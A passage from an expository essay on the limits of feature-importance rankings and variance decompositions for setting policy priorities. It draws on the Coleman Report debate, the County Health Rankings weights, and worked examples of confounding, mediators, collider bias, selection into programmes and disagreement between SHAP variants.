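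### Coleman's defence

The dispute moved to the *American Sociological Review* in *Problems in making policy inferences from the Coleman Report* (Cain, Watts and Coleman, 1970), where Coleman answered the two economists. He had already made his case for variance shares. An appendix to the 1966 study described the percentage of variance explained as the best general-purpose indicator of a relationship's strength. In 1968, replying to the economists Samuel Bowles and Henry Levin, he resisted publishing the regression coefficients, arguing that people would interpret them recklessly.

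The worry was reasonable, because readers easily take a coefficient as a prediction of how many points a given amount of spending will add, and a survey of existing schools does not support such predictions. But the formula for $U_j$ contains the square of the same coefficient, so any confounding that distorts $b_j$ also distorts the variance share, which is harder to check. Cain and Watts made roughly this reply in a footnote, arguing that if the statistics were untrustworthy, publishing a tidier number derived from them was hardly more responsible.

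### Later evidence on schools and money

In Education Next's *The Immensity of The Coleman Data Project* (2016), the economist Caroline Hoxby judged that Coleman's analysis of variance was correct as far as it went but did not justify his causal conclusion. Her main reason was selection. The survey recorded teacher traits such as experience, education and vocabulary score. Parents who meet a teacher learn much more than that, and well-placed parents use what they learn to get their children into good classrooms. The data on parents may therefore track the quality of teaching better than the data on teachers, in which case the regression attributes the effect of good teaching to the family.

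Coleman found that teachers' measured characteristics explained little of the variation in pupils' achievement. Hoxby reports that many rigorous studies have since estimated teachers' contributions from their pupils' progress and found that teachers matter a great deal. She also cites studies of charter schools that admit pupils by lottery, which suggest that strict "no-excuses" schools can greatly raise the achievement of disadvantaged children in cities. Both findings contradict the idea that schools make little difference, but neither shows what a larger budget would do for an ordinary school.

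To study the effect of money itself, Hoxby advises looking for cases in which a district's funding changed for reasons unrelated to its pupils, such as a quirk in a state's funding formula. Comparing affected and unaffected districts is then a quasi-experiment. Morgan and Jung (2016) objected in *Still No Effect of Resources, Even in the New Gilded Age?* that in some prominent studies of this type, states had changed other policies at the same time as their finances, so researchers could not cleanly separate the effects.

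Morgan and Jung repeated a Coleman-style analysis on 8,037 pupils at 559 public high schools, using a national survey that followed them from 2002 to 2012. Spending was very weakly associated with test scores, graduation and entry to college. Its only meaningful association was with how far people eventually went in education after school, and differences in family background between schools accounted for half of that association. They concluded that Coleman's finding about family background was as convincing as it had been fifty years earlier.

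That is a strong result about prediction. Cain and Watts's objection still applies, because a different allocation could have a useful effect even if the association is weak in schools as they are now funded. Morgan and Jung themselves described the working consensus of 2016 as a grudging agreement that extra money can help and that researchers should find out when. They recommended a short account of an experiment with extra resources in Austin, Texas, as showing how money can matter but often does not. Combining the older studies has not settled the question. The post *If school funding doesn’t really matter* (2024), on a Columbia University statistics blog, quotes reviewers who found the studies of school resources too varied and inconsistent for a reliable combined estimate.

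### Weights for the causes of health

The health example involves less statistics and more judgement. Since 2010 a programme at the University of Wisconsin, County Health Rankings & Roadmaps, has published data on the health of nearly every county in the United States. To score the conditions that affect health, it gave social and economic factors a weight of 40%, health behaviours 30%, clinical care 20% and the physical environment 10%. Booske, Athens and colleagues (2010), in *Different Perspectives for Assigning Weights to Determinants of Health*, explained how they had arrived at these figures. They found no literature giving the relative contributions of the four, so they consulted several sources that disagreed:

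| | Social and economic | Behaviours | Clinical care | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published estimate for early deaths, with genetics removed | 21% | 57% | 14% | 7% |
| Other health rankings | 27–40% | 37–40% | 10–27% | 5–10% |
| Their own regression | 55% | 27% | 21% | −3% |
| Equal weights, to encourage every sector to take part | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Weights they chose | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |

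They also considered the history of public health, in which social conditions had gained attention over time.

The regression row comes from standardised coefficients of 0.51, 0.25, 0.19 and −0.03, each divided by their total of 0.92. Cain and Watts had criticised the use of standardised units. The negative coefficient means that, other things being equal, counties with worse environments were very slightly healthier. In a more detailed regression on 1,265 counties, more binge drinking went with better health, and this was one of the stronger relationships in the model. Booske and colleagues stated that data of this kind could not prove that changing a factor would change health, and they gave the environment a positive weight despite its negative coefficient.

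Later work was less cautious. Hood, Gennuso and colleagues (2016), in *County Health Rankings*, ran a regression on 2015 data from 45 states, controlling for population size, rural location, age, sex and race. They estimated relative contributions of 47% for social and economic factors, 34% for behaviours, 16% for clinical care and 3% for the physical environment. They took this as broad support for the programme's weights and offered the paper as "a framework by which to prioritize health-related investments". A council that divided its health budget by these percentages would spend 3% of it on the physical environment.

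A year earlier, Park, Roubal and colleagues (2015) had shown that such percentages can change greatly with the choice of model. *Relative Contributions of a Set of Health Factors to Selected Health Outcomes* used four years of the same programme's data for 2,996 counties. In a simple regression, clinical care contributed 32.5%. When the model allowed for differences between states, that figure fell to 14.9%, and the contribution of social and economic factors rose from 36.5% to 47.3%. The state differences that Park and colleagues listed include the rules on who qualifies for Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes. Adjusting for state differences may therefore remove some of the variation in health care that governments create, which is the variation a spending decision would be about.

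The environment's share is also doubtful because its scores contained more measurement error. Park and colleagues found that such error made up between 24% and 39% of the variation in the environment scores, against 1% to 9% for the other categories. When they used a model that accounted for it, the environment's contribution rose from 4.5% to 9.7%, which suggests that a condition can rank low because it is hard to measure.

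### The case against shares that add up to 100%

In *Pivoting from decomposing correlates to developing solutions*, the health policy researchers Frakt, Jha and Glied (2020) reviewed four such breakdowns of the causes of health, including Park and colleagues' estimates and the programme's weights. All four attributed 10% to 20% to medical care. The researchers objected to dividing the credit among causes, though they did not dispute that social conditions matter enormously for health.

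One objection is that causes can work together. Phenylketonuria is an inherited disorder that leads to intellectual disability only if a child with the faulty gene also eats food containing phenylalanine. Changing either condition prevents the disability, so each is responsible for all of it. If the two shares must add up to 100%, at least one of them understates how much disability an intervention could prevent. Many deaths are similar, since a patient may die because unhealthy behaviour caused a disease and poor care failed to treat it.

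The shares also don't measure how much anyone can change a factor. Diet and exercise contribute to obesity, but programmes to change them have had little success. The shares also go out of date when treatment improves. In the 1980s medicine could do little about AIDS, and researchers attributed deaths from it entirely to behaviour. Now that effective drugs exist, an AIDS death reflects at least partly a failure of health care. Medical care's share is 10% to 20% in comparisons between places at one time, but other researchers attribute to it 40% to 50% of the gains in life expectancy since the mid-twentieth century. Both estimates can be right, because antibiotics explain none of the difference between counties if every county has them.

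Frakt and colleagues recommended evaluating interventions instead of decomposing outcomes, and complained that few people do. They estimated that spending on evaluation was less than 0.1% of the $3.5 trillion the United States spends on health care. They acknowledged that evaluations alone cannot settle priorities. An advisory committee they worked on could not agree whether to look first at housing, education or health care. Part of the difficulty is that cost per unit of health is too narrow a measure for a programme with several purposes. Housing shelters people and can help them get a job, so a ranking based on health gains alone would undervalue it. Cain and Watts's common unit of cost makes two programmes comparable only on an outcome that both parties to the decision have agreed to count.

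### What the programme said, and what it does now

*Is the County Health Rankings Model Right or Wrong?* (2019) is a reply by staff at County Health Rankings & Roadmaps to critics of the model's weights. Some critics had said the weights should add up to less than 100%, because nobody can measure every influence on health, and others had said they should add up to more, because influences overlap. The staff replied that both criticisms would apply to a model meant to explain community health, but theirs showed how they compiled the rankings. They said that no "true" set of weights existed, but that the model gave one way to think about how much each factor contributes to health, which is how many readers had used it.

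*Updates to Methods and Tools for Practical Application* (County Health Rankings & Roadmaps, 2025) states that the weights express a judgement of importance. Social and economic factors have a weight of 40% and clinical care has 20%, but this does not mean that investing in the former would bring double the return, even on the programme's own score. This is a sound reading of the weights, but it is hard to reconcile with offering a regression that supports them as a framework for investment.

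In 2024 the programme stopped ranking counties from healthiest to least healthy, partly because random variation in the data often decided the order of those in the middle. It now sorts counties nationally into ten groups with similar scores. It has also changed its weights. Social and economic factors now count for 50%, and health infrastructure and the physical environment for 25% each, according to County Health Rankings & Roadmaps' *Methods*. Health behaviours are no longer a separate category, and several of the old behaviour measures now belong to health infrastructure. The physical environment's weight has risen from 10% to 25%, although the 2016 regression gave it 3%.

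In *Making the Most of CHR&R’s Latest Data and Evidence Resources* (2026), County Health Rankings & Roadmaps staff announced that funding from the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation would end in December 2026 and that they would publish no annual data release, and therefore no new groups, this year. Current and former staff have set up the program's *Open Source Project* to keep more than fifteen years of county data available.

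## Why can a factor rank high without being a cause, and low while being one?

In Cain and Watts's example of schools on wheels, both factors were real causes and the analyst had data on both. Real surveys leave out some causes, measure others badly, and include columns that are by-products of the problem or responses to it. The easiest way to see how this affects a ranking is to invent a small example with known effects and compare those effects with the importance scores.

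Suppose a survey gives each household a health score, with higher scores meaning worse health. Two conditions affect it. Adversity, written $U$, stands for long-running trouble such as debt, chronic illness and family conflict. Food insecurity, written $F$, is difficulty affording enough food. Adversity raises food insecurity, and both worsen the health score $Y$:

$$F = 0.8U + 0.6e, \qquad Y = U + 0.1F + \text{noise}.$$

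Here $e$ covers influences on food insecurity unrelated to adversity. Both $U$ and $e$ have a variance of 1, so the variance of $F$ is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. One unit of food insecurity, which is also one standard deviation, worsens the health score by 0.1. One unit of adversity worsens it by 1.0 directly and by 0.08 through food insecurity.

### A cause missing from the data

Suppose the survey has no question about adversity, and an analyst trains a linear model on food insecurity alone. Households that are one unit higher on food insecurity are, on average, 0.8 units higher on adversity. Their health scores are therefore 0.8 worse because of adversity and 0.1 worse because of food insecurity itself, so the model's coefficient on $F$ is 0.9. Food insecurity's mean absolute SHAP value is about 0.72, whereas it would be 0.08 if the coefficient equaled the real effect of 0.1.

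Adversity is a hidden confounder here, and it makes the coefficient nine times as large as the true effect. A programme that lowered every household's food insecurity by one unit would improve health scores by 0.1, but someone who read the coefficient as an effect would expect 0.9.

Testing the model on new households would not reveal the problem. If the noise is small, food insecurity alone accounts for about 69% of the variance in health scores, and it would do just as well in any new sample from the same population, because adversity and food insecurity are correlated there too. The predictions go wrong only when someone changes food insecurity without changing adversity, for example by handing out food vouchers, which is the kind of policy the analyst wanted to assess.

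Adding adversity to the survey helps only as far as the survey measures it well. Suppose a questionnaire records adversity with errors that vary as much as adversity itself. The scores then depend on the quality of the questionnaire:

| What the survey records | Score of adversity | Score of food insecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Food insecurity only | none | 0.72 |
| Food insecurity and a noisy measure of adversity | 0.30 | 0.55 |
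| Food insecurity and an exact measure of adversity | 0.80 | 0.08 |

These scores, like the others in this example, use the common marginal form of SHAP, so the simple linear formula given earlier still holds when features are correlated. In the middle row the analyst has data on both conditions, and the weaker cause still ranks first. Food insecurity carries information about adversity that the noisy questionnaire misses, so the model relies on it. The error-prone environment scores for American counties lost credit in a similar way. Del Giudice (2024) points out more generally in *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy* that some variables may contribute more to prediction merely because researchers measure them with less error. Households can report their rent quite accurately, but few questionnaires capture chronic stress or neighbours' trust in one another.

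### Causes that vary too little

A real cause can also rank low without confounding. Suppose the households in the example also receive visits from a health service, $T$, and each unit of service improves the health score by 1.0. The amount of service is unrelated to adversity and food insecurity, and has a standard deviation of only 0.2. A model trained on $F$ and $T$ estimates the service's effect correctly, but the service's importance score is about 0.16. Food insecurity still has an importance score of 0.72, though a unit of service changes health ten times as much as a unit of food insecurity.

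The service has the larger effect even for small changes. This matters because a full unit of service is five standard deviations, which may be a bigger change than the data can support. Moving each factor by one standard deviation improves health by 0.2 for the service and 0.1 for food insecurity. If adversity were measured exactly, the scores would be in the right order, at 0.16 for the service and 0.08 for food insecurity. They still would not show the ten-to-one ratio between the effects per unit, because each score also depends on how much the factor varies.

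If every household received a service in equal amounts, the service would have an importance score of zero, like any condition that all the cases share, even though withdrawing it would harm everyone's health.

The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose built a theory of prevention around this problem in *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985). He argued that if everyone smoked twenty cigarettes a day, every standard study of individuals would lead researchers to conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease. In a sense they would be right, because susceptibility would determine who fell ill, but their conclusion would not explain why the disease was common.

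Some researchers suspected that soft drinking water contributed to deaths from heart disease. Among Scottish towns, death rates had no discernible relation to water softness, because all of Scotland's water is soft. Among towns across Britain, where water hardness varies much more, the correlation between hardness and death rates was −0.67.

Rose concluded that the causes of cases, which explain why one person falls ill rather than another, can differ from the causes of incidence, which explain why a population has many cases or few. Blood pressure varied proportionally about as much among Kenyan nomads as among London civil servants, perhaps for similar genetic reasons. Those reasons could not explain why high blood pressure was common in London and absent among the nomads.

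A feature-importance ranking can only reflect factors that differ among the cases being compared. Cleveland's 177 census tracts share the same state gun and wage laws, so both laws would score zero in any model that compares the tracts in a single year, even if they were the main reasons for the city's level of violence.

Even when a factor does vary, it can explain little of the difference between individuals and still account for most cases of a disease. In *Economic and social determinants of disease*, a commentary on Rose's paper, Marmot cites a study of British civil servants in which age, smoking and job level together explained only 7% of the individual variation in deaths from lung cancer. Yet 95% of those deaths were among smokers. Most smokers do not die of lung cancer, so smoking is a poor predictor of who will, but very few of the deaths would have happened without it.

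Marmot also shows how the level of comparison affects which policy researchers recommend. If they compare families within a village that has dirty water, they may find that children are healthier where parents boil it, and recommend boiling. Comparing villages may instead lead them to recommend building a water system, because there is less illness where the supply is clean.

Comparing countries or cities restores the variation, but it also brings back the confounding, because populations differ in many ways at once. Marmot notes the traditional suspicion of such studies, since a country with many smokers might have a high rate of lung cancer among its non-smokers. So a zero score for a shared condition gives no evidence about whether it is a cause, and getting evidence takes another kind of study.

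### Causes that act through other features

Poverty can harm people largely by changing other things that a survey also records. Suppose that each unit of poverty raises housing instability by 0.7 units, that each unit of housing instability worsens the health score by 0.5, and that poverty has no other effect on health. The total effect of poverty is then 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 per unit. Give both features a variance of 1 and train a linear model on them:

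| Features in the model | Coefficient on poverty | Score of poverty | Score of housing instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poverty and housing instability | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Poverty only | 0.35 | 0.28 | none |

When the model includes the mediator, poverty's permutation importance and drop-column importance are also zero. (Conditional SHAP, a less common variant, would give poverty half the importance it should have.) Yet reducing poverty by one unit would improve health by 0.35. A council that read the table's first row as a list of causes would fund housing support and drop its anti-poverty work, even though poverty causes part of the housing problem.

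The zero correctly measures how much poverty would affect health if housing instability were held fixed. Proposals to raise poor families' incomes don't hold it fixed, because families could use the money to stay in their homes.

Here the analyst could fix the ranking by leaving out housing instability. But an analyst who drops a feature to study poverty may need it to study something else. More detailed data make the problem worse, because each additional step between poverty and illness that a survey records reduces the importance assigned to poverty.

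In *Trying to Outrun Causality in Machine Learning*, Vowels (2022) simulated 10,000 cases with eight features and an outcome. One feature caused the outcome entirely through a mediator and had a correlation of 0.92 with it. Another was a consequence of the outcome. He trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and ranked its features by SHAP. The consequence received nearly all the importance, and the cause received almost none.

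After Vowels removed the consequence, the random forest still gave the cause little importance. It relied mainly on the mediator and on an even earlier cause that acted through the overlooked one. The ranking changed again as he removed more features. SHAP scores for a neural network trained on the same data were easier to understand, but only for someone who already knew how he had generated the data. The same methods had ranked features correctly in a simpler simulation in which all eight features caused the outcome independently.

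An analyst can delete features known to be consequences of the outcome, but in social data these are not always obvious. For example, empty houses may attract violence, and violence may also drive people from their homes.

### The Table 2 fallacy

Epidemiologists encountered the mediator problem in ordinary regression tables. In a typical medical paper, Table 1 describes the participants and Table 2 lists each feature's estimated association with the disease, adjusted for all the others. In *The Table 2 Fallacy*, Westreich and Greenland (2013) named the mistake of interpreting every row of such a table the same way.

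They used the example of a study of whether infection with HIV raises the risk of stroke. Smoking and age might affect both, so the researchers adjust for them and report three coefficients. Suppose that age affects smoking, that both affect the chance of infection, and that all three affect the risk of stroke. Then the coefficients have different meanings even if the model is perfect:

- The coefficient on HIV is its total effect on stroke.
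- The coefficient on smoking is only the part of its effect that does not pass through HIV.
- The coefficient on age is only the part of its effect that passes through neither smoking nor HIV.

Ranking the three by importance compares a total effect with two partial ones. In the poverty example, the coefficient of 0.5 on housing instability is a total effect and the coefficient of 0 on poverty is a partial one, so ranking them makes no sense.

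The problem gets worse if an unmeasured condition affects both smoking and stroke, a case Westreich and Greenland considered. The coefficient on HIV stays correct, because adjusting for smoking blocks the only route by which the condition could distort it. The coefficients on smoking and age both become wrong, even though the condition has no connection with age.

The distortion of the age coefficient can also arise in the poverty and housing example. Suppose that floods, which the survey does not record, raise housing instability by 0.5 per unit and directly worsen health by 1.0 per unit. Floods hit rich and poor alike, so a model with poverty alone still recovers poverty's total effect on health, which remains 0.35. A model with both poverty and housing instability, each again with a variance of 1, gives housing instability a coefficient of 1.48 and poverty a coefficient of −0.69. Poverty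 now has a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.55 and appears to protect health.

When a poor household and a well-off one have equally unstable housing, poverty can explain the poor household's moves but not the well-off household's. The well-off household is therefore more likely to have had a flood, which also damaged its health. So among households with the same housing instability, the poorer ones are healthier on average. Statisticians call a variable with two separate causes a collider, and they call the false association that appears when an analyst holds it fixed collider bias.

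*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) shows that collider bias can give a high score to a feature that has nothing to do with the outcome. In its simplified example, patients eat breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. Glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate in the breakfast, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus random variation with a standard deviation of 10. Diabetes affects 15% of patients, and what they ate is unrelated to whether they have it.

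If a patient has a glucose reading of 125 after eating 100 grams of carbohydrate at breakfast, the probability of diabetes is below 0.01%, because that is exactly the reading expected of a healthy patient. If the patient ate only 20 grams, the probability is about 96%, because the expected reading is about 93 for a healthy patient and 133 for a diabetic one. Breakfast is therefore very useful to a model that also has the glucose reading. In Martin and Haufe's SHAP results, a large breakfast lowers the predicted risk of diabetes. Interpreting that result as causal would lead doctors to advise patients to eat more carbohydrate.

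In social services, too, a factor can rank high without being a cause. Suppose an agency uses the number of referrals about each child and how readily the child's school makes referrals to predict which children are suffering neglect. Three referrals from a school that reports even minor injuries are less worrying than three from a school that seldom makes referrals. The school's readiness to refer will then get a sizeable importance score and lower the predicted risk of neglect, though it may have no effect on how parents behave.

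Westreich and Greenland suggested either reporting only the estimate for the main factor or fitting a separate model for each factor. In their example without the hidden condition, the model for HIV would include smoking and age, the model for smoking would leave out HIV, and the model for age would include age alone. Each model needs a diagram of what causes what, drawn from outside knowledge. A feature-importance ranking comes from one model with one fixed set of features, so a SHAP chart of 55 features is in effect a 55-row Table 2 that can't adjust for different factors in each row.

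The error is still common enough that journals keep publishing warnings about it. Vera-Ponce and Ballena-Caicedo (2026), in *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research*, cite a review that found it prevalent in oral health research. In their example, a policymaker reads that low education is a risk factor for poor blood sugar control and concludes that education programmes will improve it. The association may instead reflect unmeasured conditions such as money, the ability to understand medical information, or regular contact with the same doctor. They accept the use of such tables to describe a new disease or suggest ideas for later studies, as long as the wording does not imply causes.

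### Proxies in the SHAP developers' own example

The developers of SHAP have published a demonstration of how badly a ranking can mislead. In their article on causal insights, Dillon and colleagues simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription business, so they knew the true effect of everything. They trained an XGBoost model on eight features to predict who would renew. The three highest-ranked features were the size of the customer's discount, the money spent on advertising to the customer, and the number of bugs the customer had reported:

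| Feature | Apparent effect on renewal | True effect | Why they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount | Negative | Small and positive | Sales staff gave bigger discounts to customers who needed the product less |
| Advertising | Positive | None | The firm advertised more to frequent users and people with recent upgrades |
| Bugs reported | Positive | None | Customers who needed the product used it more, met more bugs and reported more of them |

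The data did not include how much each customer needed the product. This need affected renewal directly, and it also affected discounts and bug reports, just as adversity affects both health and food insecurity. Encountering a bug made a customer slightly less likely to renew, but the model only had the number of bugs each customer reported, which was mainly a sign of how keen the customer was.

Advertising misleads for another reason, because the data included everything that affected it. Usage and the date of the last upgrade determined most of the advertising and affected renewal themselves. But XGBoost favours simpler models, and the advertising column combined information from both, so the model used it in place of some of the real causes.

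Dillon and colleagues thought the advertising result was more dangerous than the one about bugs. A manager would notice that something was wrong with adding bugs to please customers, but more advertising sounds like a sensible way to keep customers, and the firm might have learned of its mistake only after spending the money. A recommendation about poverty or education can escape scrutiny in the same way, because it already sounds plausible.

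In the same simulation, sales calls raised renewals directly and also led to further contact with the customer, a mediator that raised renewals too. SHAP attributed most of the calls' effect to the later contacts, so it understated the effect of a sales call. The estimate improved when Dillon and colleagues trained a model on sales calls alone.

Proxies that no programme could change are easier to spot. *Household-level food-insecurity prediction from experience-scale surveys and open geospatial data* ranks the features of a model of hunger in Nigeria by mean absolute SHAP. Household wealth accounts for 30.6% of the total, latitude is second with 12.1%, and longitude is fourth with 7.7%. A household's map position therefore contributes more to the predictions than its travel time to the nearest city and unusual rainfall combined. No programme can change a village's latitude, so latitude must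 stand for something else that differs between north and south. Since the model already includes rainfall, nearby conflict and population density, it is probably something the data do not describe well.

Travel time to a city ranks third, with 8.7%. Unlike latitude, it is something a government could change by building roads. But it may also be a proxy for the crops people grow, the quality of local schools or the reach of government services. The ranking can't distinguish between these possibilities.

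### Programmes that go to the people who need them most

Discounts in the simulation looked harmful because the firm gave them to the customers most likely to leave. Public services also tend to reach people who are already in difficulty. Councils send social workers to families in trouble, schools give tutoring to pupils who are falling behind, and people apply for food assistance when they run short of food. A data column that records who received a service is therefore partly a measure of need.

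In the health example, suppose that the authority now directs the service mainly to households in adversity, so that the service's correlation with adversity is 0.8, the same as food insecurity's. The service's standard deviation is still 0.2, and each unit of it still improves health scores by 1.0. In a model trained on food insecurity and the service, without adversity, each unit of service lowers predicted health scores by 1.44. This is because, among households with equal food insecurity, one more unit of service goes with 2.44 more units of adversity, which lower scores by 2.44, while the service itself raises them by only 1.0.

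The service's mean absolute SHAP value also rises, from 0.16 to 0.23. The ranking alone doesn't justify expanding the service, nor does the sign justify closing it, though readers may draw either conclusion. The same ambiguity can arise with real data. *Predictors of persistent moderate and severe food insecurity in a longitudinal survey* reports SHAP rankings from six algorithms trained on data from Mexico during the COVID-19 pandemic. Receiving government aid was among the predictors of lasting food insecurity in most of the rankings. The rank alone cannot show whether aid was keeping people fed or reaching people who were already hungry.

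Research on SNAP food assistance shows how strong the effect of selection can be. Surveys have always found more food insecurity among SNAP households than among other poor households, even after adjusting for income, employment and family composition. In *Does SNAP Decrease Food Insecurity?*, Nord and Golla (2009) matched surveys from successive years and found 635 households that had started receiving benefits between them. Because these households had joined in different months, the researchers could reconstruct what happened before and after entry.

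| Time relative to joining SNAP | Households with very low food security |
|---|---|
| About a year before | around 8% |
| Four to six months before | nearly 20% |
| Within a few months after, and for the rest of the first ten months | around 12% |

Households joined the programme after their situation had deteriorated, and it improved soon afterwards. If they were surveyed a year before entry and again a few months after it, very low food security would appear to rise from 8% to 12%, and the programme would look harmful. But compared with the months just before entry, very low food security fell by about a third.

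Nord and Golla did not treat the fall as proof of what SNAP had achieved, since some households would have recovered without it and others would have got worse. Later research has not settled the size of the benefit. *How much does SNAP Matter?* (2025) estimates the programme's effect using differences in states' administrative rules, which affect who joins. It finds no significant improvement in food security on average, though the effects are more positive for households in the middle of the distribution. Neither study supports the suggestion from a raw comparison that SNAP does harm.

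Adjusting for a measure of need often isn't enough because the measure is noisy, just as adjusting for a noisy questionnaire didn't remove the influence of adversity. Barnow (1972) showed this for Head Start, the federal preschool programme for poor American children, in *Conditions for the Presence or Absence of a Bias in Treatment Effect*. He simulated 2,000 children and a programme that had no effect. The children who attended had an average ability of 4, and the others averaged 6. The evaluator knew only each child's score on an earlier test, and half of the variance in those scores within each group was random error.

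The regression adjusted for the earlier test and still found that the programme lowered children's later scores by about one point. The size of the error follows from the quality of the test. In general, the false effect is

$$(1 - P)(\mu_{\text{programme}} - \mu_{\text{others}}),$$

where each $\mu$ is a group's average ability and $P$ is the share of the test's variance that reflects real ability. With $P = 0.5$, that gives 0.5 × (4 − 6) = −1. A perfect test would remove the bias and a useless one would leave all of it.

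But selection does not always ruin an evaluation. Barnow was responding to the psychologists Campbell and Erlebacher, who had written as if the usual methods would always make such programmes look harmful. In another simulation, he gave the places to the children with the lowest scores on the earlier test. The neediest children still attended, but the false effect nearly disappeared, at 0.02 points. Selection depended only on the test score, which the evaluator had, so comparing children with equal scores left no hidden difference in need.

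A public agency that allocates a service by a recorded score can therefore supply unusually good evidence about that service. An agency that relies on applications and staff judgement usually cannot, because its records leave out much of what the staff and applicants knew.

### Why social conditions are especially exposed

Social conditions are rarely independent of one another, but features in some other fields can be nearly so. In the simulated subscription business, for example, the model estimated the effect of the regional economy correctly because nothing else in the data varied with it.

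Factors linked to violence tend to occur together. The UC Davis policy brief on violence associates community violence with economic inequality, limited education, concentrated poverty and low collective efficacy. The 55 features in Pear and colleagues' model include separate measures of employment, income, education, households headed by women and economic segregation. These features describe overlapping aspects of the same disadvantage, and a model can divide the importance among them.

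Suppose deprivation worsens an outcome by 0.6 for each standard deviation, and a table contains three nearly identical measures of it. A model that spreads its weight evenly gives each column a coefficient of 0.2 and a score of 0.16. An unrelated condition with half the effect of deprivation scores 0.24 and ranks first. Adding up the three columns would give deprivation its proper score of 0.48, but an analyst would do this only after deciding that they measure the same thing. If the table had contained a single well-chosen measure of deprivation instead, that measure would have ranked first. The ranking therefore depends partly on how many questions the survey's designers asked about each subject.

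Social conditions also share causes that nobody records. A factory closure can empty houses, reduce incomes, weaken schools and strain families within a few years, and each of these can score high in a model of violence. An analyst can separate their effects only by comparing places where one has changed and the others have not. Such places may be few and unusual in other ways. Data on more neighbourhoods of the same kind would make the estimates more precise but would not remove the influence of the closure.

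The conditions also worsen one another over time. A family falls behind on rent and loses its home, the move costs a parent a job, and the lost wages make another eviction more likely. To estimate the effect of an eviction on health, an analyst needs to adjust for the family's earlier poverty, because poverty makes eviction more likely and also harms health. To estimate the effect of that earlier poverty, the analyst must not adjust for the eviction, because eviction is one of the ways poverty harms health.

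Most tables used for rankings have one row per family or neighbourhood per year, with poverty and evictions in the same row, so they do not show which came first within the year. Even with monthly records, an analyst would need separate models for poverty and eviction, each with its own list of features.

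## Would another analyst get the same ranking?

An analyst producing a ranking chooses an importance measure, a training algorithm and a set of columns, and a colleague with the same data could reasonably choose differently. If these choices change which condition comes first, the ranking is a weak basis for spending, whatever the causes of the problem turn out to be.

### Different measures of importance

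When the features of a linear model are independent, drop-column importance is half of permutation importance, so both measures rank the features in the same order. The rankings can differ when features are correlated. If a feature has a correlation of 0.9 with one other feature and none with the rest, its permutation importance is still $2b^2s^2$, but its drop-column importance falls from $b^2s^2$ to $b^2s^2(1 - 0.9^2) = 0.19b^2s^2$.

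This can reverse a ranking. In the following linear model, every feature has a standard deviation of 1, poverty and unemployment have a correlation of 0.9, and vacancy is unrelated to both:

| | Coefficient | Permutation importance | Drop-column importance | Mean absolute SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poverty | 1 | 2 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Unemployment | 1 | 2 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Vacancy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

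Vacancy ranks last on two measures and first on the third. Dropping either poverty or unemployment alone raises the error only slightly, because each carries most of the same information as the other. Dropping both would raise it by 3.8, about fifteen times vacancy's score.

Interactions can separate the measures further. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* gives the example of an outcome that depends only on the product of two independent conditions, Z and W. The data also include Q, a proxy for Z that has no influence of its own. If Q and Z have a correlation of 0.9, the share of the explainable variance credited to each feature is as follows:

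| | Used alone | Added to the other two (drop-column) | Shapley average over all orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 0 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| W | 0 | 1 | 0.635 |
| Q | 0 | 0 | 0.135 |

The paper treats these as correct answers to different questions. A feature's value when used alone matters to someone who wants a cheap measurement for screening cases, and its value when added to the others matters to someone buying data. The Shapley average suits someone who wants to share credit among several measurements of the same thing. Similarly, Reyero Lobo and colleagues say of house prices that the number of rooms should lose credit for overlapping with floor area if the analyst cares about unique information, but not if the analyst cares about general usefulness. A council choosing between programmes has none of these aims, so its purpose can't settle which measure to use.

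### Two versions of SHAP

Even two analysts who use SHAP can get different rankings. SHAP needs the expected prediction when only some of the features are known, and there are two ways to calculate it. If an analyst knows only that a neighbourhood has high unemployment, marginal SHAP fills in the poverty rate by drawing from all neighbourhoods, rich and poor. Conditional SHAP draws only from neighbourhoods with similar unemployment, most of which are poor.

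One possible linear model has coefficients of 1 for unemployment, 0.4 for vacancy and 0 for poverty. The features have the same correlations and spreads as in the first table.

| | Marginal SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Vacancy | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Poverty | 0 | 0.36 |

Conditional SHAP moves poverty from last place to second, though the model never uses it. If the analyst reveals poverty first, the expected prediction rises in a poor neighbourhood, because unemployment is probably high there too. If the analyst reveals unemployment first, poverty adds nothing. Averaging the two orders gives poverty a credit of 0.45 times its value and a mean absolute score of 0.36.

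*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that only the marginal version of SHAP guarantees a score of zero for a feature that the model ignores. But marginal SHAP uses the model's predictions for combinations that hardly exist, such as very high unemployment with very low poverty, where a flexible model has little data to constrain its predictions.

Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026) write in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* that the original work on SHAP used conditional expectations, but that the marginal version is now dominant and is what the most widely used software computes. One practical reason, according to Cickovic and Serafino, is that the conditional version requires an estimate of how all the features vary together, which takes a great deal of computation when there are many of them.

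### Models that predict equally well

The ranking depends on the choice of model as well as the choice of measure. Suppose the outcome is half of poverty plus half of unemployment plus random noise with a variance of 1, and the two features again have a correlation of 0.9. A model that uses both features has an R² of 0.49, and a model that uses only one of them has an R² of 0.46. In a sample of a few hundred neighbourhoods, chance could easily hide that difference. But poverty's mean absolute SHAP value is 0.40 in the model that uses both, 0.76 in the poverty-only model and zero in the unemployment-only model.

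A Rashomon set is the set of models that predict about as well as the best one. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same incident. The set is larger when the outcome is noisy or there is little data, because the data rule out fewer models.

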